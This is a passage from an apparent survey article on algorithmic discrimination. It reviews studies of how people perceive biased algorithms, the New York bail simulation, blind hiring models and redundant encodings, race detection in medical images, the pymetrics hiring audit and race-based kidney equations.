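In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that people, including members of stigmatised groups, are less likely to see bias in a racial or gender disparity when it comes from an algorithm, because they expect an algorithm to treat everyone equally. When the disparity came from an algorithm, people were also more willing to endorse the stereotypes behind it and less willing to act against it. Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, ran seven studies on the same assumption and tied it to a belief that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional than people. *For Me or Against Me?* similarly reports that people who received an unfavourable decision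 themselves thought it fairer, and minded it less, when it came from AI.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed participants a series of loan applicants, each with a prediction about repayment. The predictions were identical, but some participants believed an analyst had made them and others believed a statistical model had. People judged the model less fair, and the gap was more likely to widen when the errors were biased against women. They rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, who attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on this research too, so differences between laboratories'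 methods are unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results. It may matter that Mok's participants watched the errors accumulate one by one, whereas most of Bigman's read a summary of a finished investigation.

A recent pair of experiments found a weaker version of the original effect. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026), in *When AI is sexist*, gave 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States a made-up news report about sexism by AI, sexism by human experts or officials, or an unrelated subject. In both countries people thought sexism by AI was less threatening to women than sexism by humans. In Türkiye the average ratings were 4.52 out of 7 for AI and 5.56 for humans. But people didn't perceive significantly less discrimination when the sexism came from AI, and they were just as willing to protest, donate or sign a petition. This last result is weak evidence about how people respond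 to AI, because neither report about sexism made them more willing to act than the unrelated report did.

How a company explains its system may matter more than the fact that it is automated. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) asked 366 African Americans about a hospital chain whose face-recognition system had discriminated against Black doctors. Participants were less willing to recommend the hospitals if they learned that unrepresentative training data had caused the discrimination (3.24 out of 7, against 4.04 otherwise). People from the groups concerned showed no such added negative reaction when a company's algorithm had relied on statistics about their group, which the researchers think may come across as objective information. Northeastern University describes a hiring experiment in which people judged algorithms fairest when companies made them blind to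 race, sex and age. They also thought better of those companies and were more eager to apply. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to advertise blindness, whether or not it makes the results fairer.

Explaining how algorithms reproduce prejudice may do little to make people more critical of them. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 716 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Telling them that algorithms learn from past human decisions and repeat their biases made little or no difference to their views. Information about the history of injustice in hiring made white participants more critical of the algorithm but made participants from racial minorities more favourable to it. The researchers suggest that reminding people of past human prejudice makes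 an algorithm look objective by comparison. If so, publicising past discrimination could lead the people an algorithm harms to view it more favourably.

### Whether evidence could count against the view

Critics complain that the view lets its proponents dismiss any objection. Someone who defends equal treatment is using abstract liberalism, and someone who says that discrimination has declined is minimizing it. Yet discrimination may have declined in a given occupation, and a gap between groups may come from a difference in age. Identifying an argument as one of these frames also doesn't refute it. The Office of Legal Counsel's claim that the law protects individuals, whatever the totals for each group, matches the description of abstract liberalism almost word for word, but that doesn't make it wrong, and many people sincerely hold it as a moral principle.

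The best reply is to leave motives aside and look at effects, as Watson-Daniels recommends. If the study of the hospital tool had found that Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill, the charge of hidden racism would have lost most of its force. Part of the wider disagreement is also factual. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that liberals and racial minorities rated algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups as highly as neutral ones, while conservatives and white people rated them as badly as discriminatory ones. It attributes the split partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Watson-Daniels also cites the philosopher Derrick Darby, who wants moral arguments against racial inequality that hold however that inequality is explained.

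Another objection is that nobody can measure a racial disparity without the racial categories that proponents of this view distrust. Hanna and colleagues accept this and want researchers to keep measuring race, provided they say who assigned the categories and why. The Office of Legal Counsel also calls the official categories arbitrary, but wants the government to stop relying on them. In Hanna and colleagues' view, abandoning the categories would leave the inequality in place and remove the means of seeing it. A drawback of their approach is that a regulator comparing thousands of employers needs the same few categories from all of them, however crude, and can't tailor the measure of race to each case.

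Finally, defenders of algorithms say that a written rule is easier to examine than a recruiter's mind, and there is some psychological support for this. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in the decisions of an algorithm trained on their own choices than in the choices themselves, even when the two were identical. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, this was still true among women and Black participants, and when the researchers paid people for accurate judgements. But participants found just as much bias in other people's decisions as in the algorithm's, so the algorithm helped them see their own prejudice but gives no special advantage to an outsider looking for someone else's.

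Outsiders also need access. Obermeyer and colleagues had it for the hospital tool, but Derek Mobley's lawyers have not seen Workday's bias tests.

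## The view that algorithms can be fairer than the people they replace

People who hold this view accept that an algorithm can discriminate, but they compare it with the people it would replace. An employer who scraps a biased hiring program goes back to relying on recruiters, who may be more biased and are harder to check. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest statement of the view. It argues that discrimination is easier to prove and correct when an algorithm is involved, provided the law makes companies keep the right records. Without such rules, it warns, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

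Kleinberg and colleagues read the story of Amazon's recruiting tool differently from most critics. If a model trained on past hiring mostly picks men, the company has learned something about its managers. It could then train a new model on a better label, such as employees' productivity after they were hired. Kleinberg and colleagues think this would help more than dropping the model and returning to the same managers, as press reports suggest Amazon did.

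### The human baseline

The main evidence about recruiters comes from experiments with made-up applicants. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported a 50 per cent advantage for white-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the difference at about 3.2 percentage points, on a base of 6.5 per cent. In a much larger experiment, published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. White-sounding names still had an advantage, which Gao and colleagues give as 1.6 percentage points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The smaller gap doesn't show that discrimination halved, because the two experiments covered different employers and jobs.

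Kleinberg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which matched white and Black applicants applied to different firms. Among those without a criminal record, employers called back 34 per cent of the white applicants and 14 per cent of the Black applicants. Among those with a record, the figures were 17 and 5 per cent, so white applicants with a record were called back slightly more often than Black applicants without one.

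These experiments show that employers discriminate on average, but a rejected applicant has to show that a particular employer did. The Supreme Court applied this distinction in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), when it required a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer to prove discrimination in his own case. He had presented statistics showing that death sentences were more common when the offender was Black and the victim white.

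Asking managers why they chose as they did may not help, because they can lie or may not know. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger if others were present. They asked the participants about this in every way they could think of, but the participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference. Hiring records often can't show the reason either. If a company has filled a job ten times in five years and twenty qualifications might matter, there are too few people to compare candidates with similar qualifications.

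### What an investigator can ask of a program

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an investigator with access to a model and its training procedure can look up what the developer chose to predict, alter one fact about an applicant to see whether the score changes, or retrain the model with a different label.

Researchers can run such tests on a scale that would be impossible with recruiters. Gao and colleagues gave 24,024 pairs of résumés to each of fourteen language models. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, propose automating the tests so that companies can repeat them whenever they retrain a model (*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, 2026). In their demonstration, language models wrote résumés for 100 invented candidates and then added details such as sex, age or disability. On most measures, a typical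 matching program's treatment of the altered résumés stayed within tolerance. One of the few borderline results concerned the neutral versions, so a warning does not always indicate prejudice.

Tests that swap names or other details can also miss unfair rules. The earlier rule requiring five years of unbroken work would pass such a test, although it excludes more women than men.

To find where a gap comes from, Kleinberg and colleagues divide it into parts. Let *D* stand for the difference between two groups' averages. Then

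*D*(score) = *D*(*f*) + [*D*(*g*) − *D*(*f*)] + [*D*(*h*) − *D*(*g*)] + [*D*(score) − *D*(*h*)]

Here *f* is how well people would do the job, *g* is the label the developer uses instead, and *h* is the ideal prediction of that label from the chosen features. The equation is always true because the added terms cancel. It is useful because each bracket corresponds to a different choice: the label, the features and the training procedure.

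In the earlier hiring example, half the men and half the women were qualified, so *D*(*f*) is 0. The managers hired 30 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women, so *D*(*g*) is 0.15. The model was given each applicant's sex and reproduced those rates exactly, so the last two brackets are 0. The whole gap therefore comes from using the managers' decisions as the label.

Kleinberg and colleagues regard *D*(*f*) as the disadvantage that exists before anyone builds a program. Investigators can only estimate it, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done.

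### The selective-labels problem

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant, and an employer sees the work of only the people it hires. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants look the same on paper, but a judge notices something worrying about 40 of them and jails those 40. Of the 60 released, 6 miss their court date, so a model trained on those 60 would estimate the risk at 10 per cent. If half of the jailed defendants would also have missed court, releasing all 100 would result in 26 missed court dates rather than the 10 the model predicts.

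Prejudice in hiring can distort the data used to train a model. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. The company's records will then show women doing worse than men with similar résumés, and a model trained on those records will underrate women.

Anyone who claims that an algorithm would decide better than humans has to deal with this problem, because the algorithm would release or hire some people whom humans turned away.

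### The New York bail simulation

The best-known attempt to test this view is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which used records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. In the main sample of 554,689 defendants, judges released 73.6 per cent, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date.

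The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The model combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its predictions differed most from the judges' decisions for high-risk defendants. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed court.

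To avoid guessing what jailed defendants would have done, the researchers first looked only at which released defendants judges should have jailed. Within a given courthouse and period, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 per cent of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates. The model could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more, chosen from the people the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record.

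The researchers then simulated letting the model decide every case. They assumed that the defendants whom the judges had jailed would have missed court as often as similar defendants whom the judges had released. The model could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed 42 per cent fewer people with the same number of missed court dates. The 2019 paper describes the second result as no increase in "crime", by which it means failure to appear in court.

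Because the filled-in outcomes might be too optimistic, Kleinberg and colleagues also tested a worst case, in which the most lenient judges had been right about everyone they jailed. The model still cut missed court dates by 14.4 per cent, or the number of people jailed by 18.5 per cent. The model also outperformed judges on data from 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large American counties, though by less than in the main New York estimates.

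Part of the model's advantage seems to come from consistency. The researchers trained another model to predict the judges' own decisions, and following its predictions worked better than following the judges' actual decisions. The judges were apparently reacting to things missing from the records, perhaps a defendant's manner in court, that misled them more often than helped them. A model that copies many judges leaves out such reactions but, like the St George's program, keeps any prejudice the judges share.

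The simulation assumes that judges would always follow the model, but people frequently override algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). An older experiment suggests that judges take some notice. In Philadelphia in 1981, eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on simple statistical predictions, and their decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions did.

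In later work on New York, the economist Ashesh Rambachan makes a more limited claim. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that "at least 20%" of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. As a minimum, this is compatible with the earlier results, but it doesn't show that most judges do worse than a model.

### Whether the bail model was racially fairer

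Better predictions did not by themselves reduce the racial disparity in jail. The table compares four ways of choosing whom to detain, each of which keeps the same number of people in jail.

| Who or what decides | Black share of those jailed | Black or Hispanic share | Missed court dates compared with judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 57.3% | 88.9% | – |
| Model, with no racial limits | 59.8% | 90.1% | −24.7% |
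| Model, with the judges' racial shares as a ceiling | 57.3% | 88.9% | −24.6% |
| Model, with equal release rates for each group | 48.8% | 82.0% | −23.0% |

The improvement in the last row came from a rule that the researchers added. Without it, the model jailed a slightly larger share of Black defendants than the judges did. The researchers ranked defendants separately within each racial group and stopped jailing members of a group once that group reached its limit. This barely weakened the model's performance, but it explicitly uses race, which supporters of colour-blindness reject.

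Kleinberg and colleagues make a different argument for racial fairness. If the city used the model to jail 42 per cent fewer people, most of those spared would be Black or Hispanic, because those groups make up about nine in ten inmates. This large benefit would come from jailing fewer people overall rather than from treating the groups more equally.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), by the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, found that two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York came from the way judges made decisions, not from differences in risk. According to a summary of the research with the same title, 87 per cent of judges released white defendants more often than equally risky Black defendants.

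In their other study, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied the same standard to a model that did not use race. They measured

Δ = (1 − *m*) × (gap among defendants who would behave) + *m* × (gap among those who would not)

where each gap is the white release rate minus the Black release rate, and *m* is the share of all defendants who, if released, would miss court or face a new arrest. To estimate the behaviour of people whom judges had jailed, they compared judges with different release rates and extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. For example, if misconduct is 20 per cent among defendants released by judges who free 80 per cent, and 22 per cent for judges who free 90 per cent, a straight line gives 24 per cent for all defendants. The researchers did this separately for Black and white defendants.

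At an overall release rate of 73 per cent, the model recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. This disparity accounted for 77 per cent of the racial gap in its recommendations. It arose mainly among defendants who would have missed court or faced a new arrest, for whom the model wrongly recommended release more often if they were white.

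The 77 per cent is a share of a different gap from the judges', so it doesn't mean the model is worse than they are. But a model can predict better than judges and still treat equally risky people of different races unequally.

### Screening résumés and pricing loans

In hiring, the result depends on how developers design the model. *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, compared résumé-screening models with a Fortune 500 company's recruiters. A conventional model, trained on the company's past choices of which interviewees to hire, selected candidates who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters selected, but far fewer of them were Black or Hispanic. A second model gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, such as people from groups the company had seldom interviewed, and learned from the results. Its candidates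 were also more likely to be hired than the recruiters', and they were more diverse.

The company knew the outcome only for applicants it had interviewed, so one of the researchers' checks used differences in leniency between résumé screeners, much as the bail studies used differences between judges. A weakness remains, because the study counts a candidate as good if the company's own interviewers wanted to hire that person.

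In lending, Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace did not need the missing outcomes because they studied prices. Their *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* looks at mortgages that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. Those companies set the charge for credit risk, so lenders have no risk-based reason to charge Black or Hispanic borrowers more than white borrowers in the same risk category. A 2019 draft reported that algorithmic lenders still charged them more, but that the gap was 40 per cent smaller than at face-to-face lenders. People often quote that figure in support of algorithms, but in the version published in 2022 the two kinds of lender had similar disparities on these mortgages. Algorithmic lenders had smaller disparities only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration.

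More accurate predictions may widen gaps between groups. Gao and colleagues cite research by Andreas Fuster and others, who found that machine learning improved predictions in credit markets but increased disparities between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the extra accuracy.

Staff at Barcelona's public employment agency search for candidates with a commercial program called TalentClue. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for jobs with middling salaries women's impact ratio for reaching the shortlist was 0.786. People aged 55 and over were missing altogether, although they made up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3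 over the period, but there was no comparison group of staff working without the program, so nobody can tell whether the software helped.

### Choosing, paying for and inspecting a fairer program

Critics reply that a fairer algorithm helps only if an institution chooses to use it that way. A city could use the bail model to jail fewer people, or to jail just as many and have fewer missed court dates. A company could choose the conventional résumé model because it is simpler. This objection doesn't undermine the finding that New York judges could have achieved the same results while jailing fewer people, which held even under the worst-case assumption. But it does mean that the simulation shows what courts could do with a model and doesn't predict what they will do.

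A fairer algorithm also costs money. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that many public agencies can't build their own systems and must buy from vendors, who can charge high prices for updates once the agency has installed the product. An agency that can't pay may keep using a model trained on outdated data. Storing every version of the data and model for investigators adds to the expense, though the authors expect that companies can automate this at reasonable cost.

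The objection about access is more damaging, because the case for algorithms depends on people being able to test them. TalentClue's owner did not show its matching rules to the Barcelona agency or to the auditors, and the agency kept no record of the candidates the program left out. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the auditing company Eticas, also cites research on a New York City law that requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Only 5 per cent of the employers covered had publicly posted an audit, and 96 per cent of the published audits reported passing impact ratios. Employers with bad results may not have published them. Kleinberg and colleagues did ask for stronger rules, but until those exist, a rejected applicant may find a program as hard to question as a recruiter.

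A flaw in a popular hiring program can shut the same person out of many jobs, whereas a biased recruiter affects one employer's applicants. Researchers have studied this risk with data from the hiring-software company pymetrics. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software, although Workday says many employers in the lawsuit against it had not switched on one of the disputed features. Paired-résumé experiments show that human prejudice is also widespread, but recruiters differ, so an applicant rejected by one may still impress another.

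Bias in an algorithm is also easier to fix when one company controls it. The manufacturer of the hospital tool could remove most of its bias by changing the outcome it was trained to predict. No one could retrain thousands of doctors or recruiters that quickly, but the manufacturer acted only after outside researchers had obtained the data and found the fault.

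## Does withholding race and gender remove the prejudice?

Without the applicants' sex as an input, the earlier hiring model scored every qualified person at 0.45, so the gap disappeared. But the model's only remaining input was whether the applicant was qualified. Real applications contain far more information, and some of it helps to predict the applicant's sex.

Suppose the company also records whether applicants list membership of a certain club. Of the 500 qualified women, 400 list it, and of the 500 qualified men, 50 do. The managers ignored the club, hiring 60 per cent of the qualified men and 30 per cent of the qualified women whether or not they listed it. The company now deletes the column for sex, keeps the one for the club, and retrains the model.

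| Qualified applicants | Men | Women | Hired by the managers | Blind model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the club | 50 | 400 | 30 men + 120 women = 150 | 150 / 450 = 0.333 |
| Don't list it | 450 | 100 | 270 men + 30 women = 300 | 300 / 550 = 0.545 |

The average scores for qualified men and women are

men: (50 × 0.333 + 450 × 0.545) / 500 = 0.52

women: (400 × 0.333 + 100 × 0.545) / 500 = 0.38

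The gap is about 15 points. It was 30 points when the model knew each applicant's sex, so about half of it has survived.

The model uses the club because doing so reduces its error. If it gives everyone 0.45, the squared error against the managers' decisions is 247.5. With the two scores in the table, it falls to 236.4. In effect the model is guessing who is a man, since each score equals

0.3 + 0.3 × (probability that the applicant is a man)

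That probability is 50/450, or 0.11, for people who list the club and 450/550, or 0.82, for people who don't. It averages 0.75 for the men and 0.25 for the women. The difference, 0.50, is the share of the gap that remains. If the application held enough other clues to bring the averages to 0.95 and 0.05, the difference would be 0.90 and 27 of the 30 points would remain.

Withholding sex also changes whom the model disadvantages. Scores fall from 0.6 to 0.33 for the 50 men in the club and rise from 0.3 to 0.55 for the 100 women outside it, so the model penalises people whose records resemble women's. With a cut-off of 0.5, 450 qualified men and 100 qualified women pass. This is better for women than the model that was given their sex, which would have failed all of them, but the impact ratio is 0.22, lower than the managers' own ratio of 0.5.

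### Redundant encodings

Computer scientists say that such data contain a redundant encoding of sex, meaning that the information is still there after someone deletes the column that records it. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination through redundant encodings among the practices that a definition of fairness should rule out, along with redlining, the refusal to serve certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

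Their own definition starts from the people the model judges. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be a measure, between 0 and 1, of how much two applicants differ in ways that matter for the job, and let *D* measure how much their chances of being selected differ. A fair model *M* satisfies

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of applicants. Two qualified applicants to the company differ in no way that matters, so *d* is 0 and they must have the same chance. The club can't affect it, whether or not anybody has noticed that the club is a proxy. The difficulty is that somebody has to supply *d*. Dwork and colleagues call this one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and they suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might do it and publish the result.

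The company could also delete the mention of the club, but Amazon's engineers found when they edited out the word "women's" that other words can indicate gender too. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a model denied the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones. And some proxies are worth keeping. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) gives the example of a loan applicant whose job history includes "nurse". The word suggests that the applicant is a woman, but a bank can hardly assess a loan without considering employment.

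The standard legal account of this problem is Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which summarised the account for the EEOC a year earlier, separates models that are "not good enough" from models that are "too good". A model of the first kind has learned from tainted examples. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reject them too. The club is an example of this, because it predicts what the managers did but has nothing to do with the work.

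A model is "too good" when it relies on a proxy that accurately predicts what the employer wants to know. Evolv, which built software to predict which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, that distance can also be closely related to race. Evolv dropped it, but other companies used it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a fact must track race before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be before an employer may use it anyway. They doubt that disparate impact law handles such cases well, since the law usually accepts accurate prediction of something relevant to the job as a justification.

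An employer could also pick proxies on purpose to hide discrimination. Barocas and Selbst think this is the lesser worry because discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer has little need for such an expensive way to hide it.

### Race in X-rays

A person reading a file can see a clue such as a club or a college, but models can also detect race in medical images, from which radiologists generally believe they can't tell it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models reached 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

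The researchers found no simple explanation for how the models predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model given age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Removing information about bone density made little difference. A model that saw one ninth of a chest X-ray usually did almost as well as one that saw all of it, so cropping out one part of the image would not prevent a model from predicting race. Some information about race remained even in images shrunk to four pixels by four.

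Those models were trained to predict race. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), also tested a model trained only to detect disease. The researchers replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict race, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The resulting model reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. So a model trained without race labels can still encode information about race.

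The new layer showed that race was recoverable, but not that the disease predictions depended on it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that X-ray models for single diseases contained about as much racial information as a model trained on ImageNet's everyday pictures. This suggests that the disease models relied on race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all. The same paper reports that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, explain much of the models' ability to detect race.

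Other data reveal less about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could accurately predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but not race. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and it didn't carry over well to other hospitals. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, found that models could learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, whereas Cheng, in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings*, found that race remained hard to infer and that additional electronic health information helped little. Redundant encoding therefore has to be measured in each dataset, since it may not always defeat blindness.

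### Four million applications scored on games

The largest test of a blind system in real hiring is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The company pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

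Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish between the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role and that of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, on average 58.2 per cent of applicants. An applicant without a recommendation had little chance of reaching a human recruiter. The models' inputs did not include race, sex, names or résumés. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers it had funded confirmed that the training of the seven models they inspected included limits on adverse impact.

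Taken together, the recommendations look fair by the regulators' measure. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of white, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic, 53.3 per cent of Asian and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3, or 0.90, which is above the 0.8 threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similar totals.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratio separately for each position, following US guidelines for employers. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

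| | Black applicants | Asian applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough applicants to test | 772 | 883 | 877 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Same share without the correction for testing many positions | 17.6% | 8.5% | 1.9% |

About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them, and 31 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If every group had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

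Pooling hides disparities at individual positions because it averages positions that have large gaps with positions that have small ones. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for each of ten positions. A tool recommends 60 white and 57 Black applicants at nine of them, and 60 white and 30 Black applicants at the tenth. Over all ten, the rates are 60 and 54.3 per cent, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.9, but at the tenth position it is 0.5. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for jobs in finance. In the pymetrics data, averaging with small gaps probably matters more than cancellation, since so few positions put white applicants at a disadvantage.

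The audit guidance for New York City's law on hiring software gives a worked example that appears to merge data from many employers. Audits done that way would miss a position like the tenth, which may be one reason nearly all the audits published under the law report passing ratios.

The other main finding is that the models rejected more people everywhere they applied than independent decisions would produce. Of those who applied to four positions, 10 per cent received no recommendation at all. If each rejection were independent and happened at the average rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would be about 3 per cent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent received none. Bommasani and colleagues also made a more careful comparison using each position's actual rejection rate, and the excess remained. By contrast, the responses to 83,000 invented applications that Kline, Rose and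 Walters sent to large employers closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

The likely reason is that pymetrics stored each person's gameplay for 330 days and reused it, so someone who played badly once, by the models' standards, took the same results to every employer. In 42 cases, different employers also shared a model. The rejected people would still have been recommended for some jobs. When pymetrics ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of its models, even the least favoured applicant got 52 recommendations. But an applicant would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, rather than the 10 needed if the decisions had been independent.

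The study shows that a company can withhold race, test for bias and still produce large racial gaps in particular jobs, but it doesn't show why. The researchers did not test whether gameplay reveals race, and they had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't say how much of the gap reflects prejudice in the choice of model employees and how much reflects differences relevant to the work. They also couldn't check whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. About 60 per cent of applicants had no recorded race, which excluded many positions from the count. Bommasani and colleagues think this makes their totals too low. The data also come from one vendor with an unusual method, and don't cover what happened after the recommendation.

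### When leaving race out helps

Blindness can still help. In the club example, it halved the gap in scores. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tried a stricter form of blindness on chest X-rays. They altered the numbers that existing models use to describe an image so that no weighted sum of them could recover the patient's sex, race or age. Models trained on the altered numbers had smaller gaps between age groups in how often they wrongly called sick patients healthy. The improvement they report is for age, and they cite earlier research which found that removing such information doesn't guarantee fair results.

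The strongest case for leaving race out comes from a much simpler formula. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. In 1999 researchers changed the equation to give Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same creatinine. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces the change to studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the theory was that Black Americans have more muscle, and the adjustment raised their estimates by about 16 per cent.

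*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that a patient in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once the estimate of kidney function falls below 20. If a white patient and a Black patient both have an unadjusted estimate of 18, the white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is multiplied by 1.16, which raises it to 20.9. The Black patient can't start to build up waiting time until the unadjusted estimate has dropped to about 17.2.

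OPTN, the organisation that runs the transplant system, banned race-inclusive equations for estimating kidney function in June 2022. Its policy *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* also required hospitals, from 5 January 2023, to find the Black patients on their lists whom the old equation had delayed and credit them with the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, with no significant change for other candidates.

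Fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit, partly because the proof had to come from old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 38 per cent of the 274 eligible patients at one hospital lacked the necessary results.

This history supports both sides. Removing race from the equation stopped the harm, but repairing it required a policy that took account of race, because hospitals had to know which patients were Black. The new equation still uses age and sex, and according to *CYSTATIN C* it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in everyone else. A better measurement may correct this. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study, found that two race-free equations based on creatinine were less accurate for Black patients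 than for white ones. Equations that also used cystatin C, another substance in the blood, showed no such difference. In the same study, dropping the old race factor did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black patients.

### When a model needs to know race or sex

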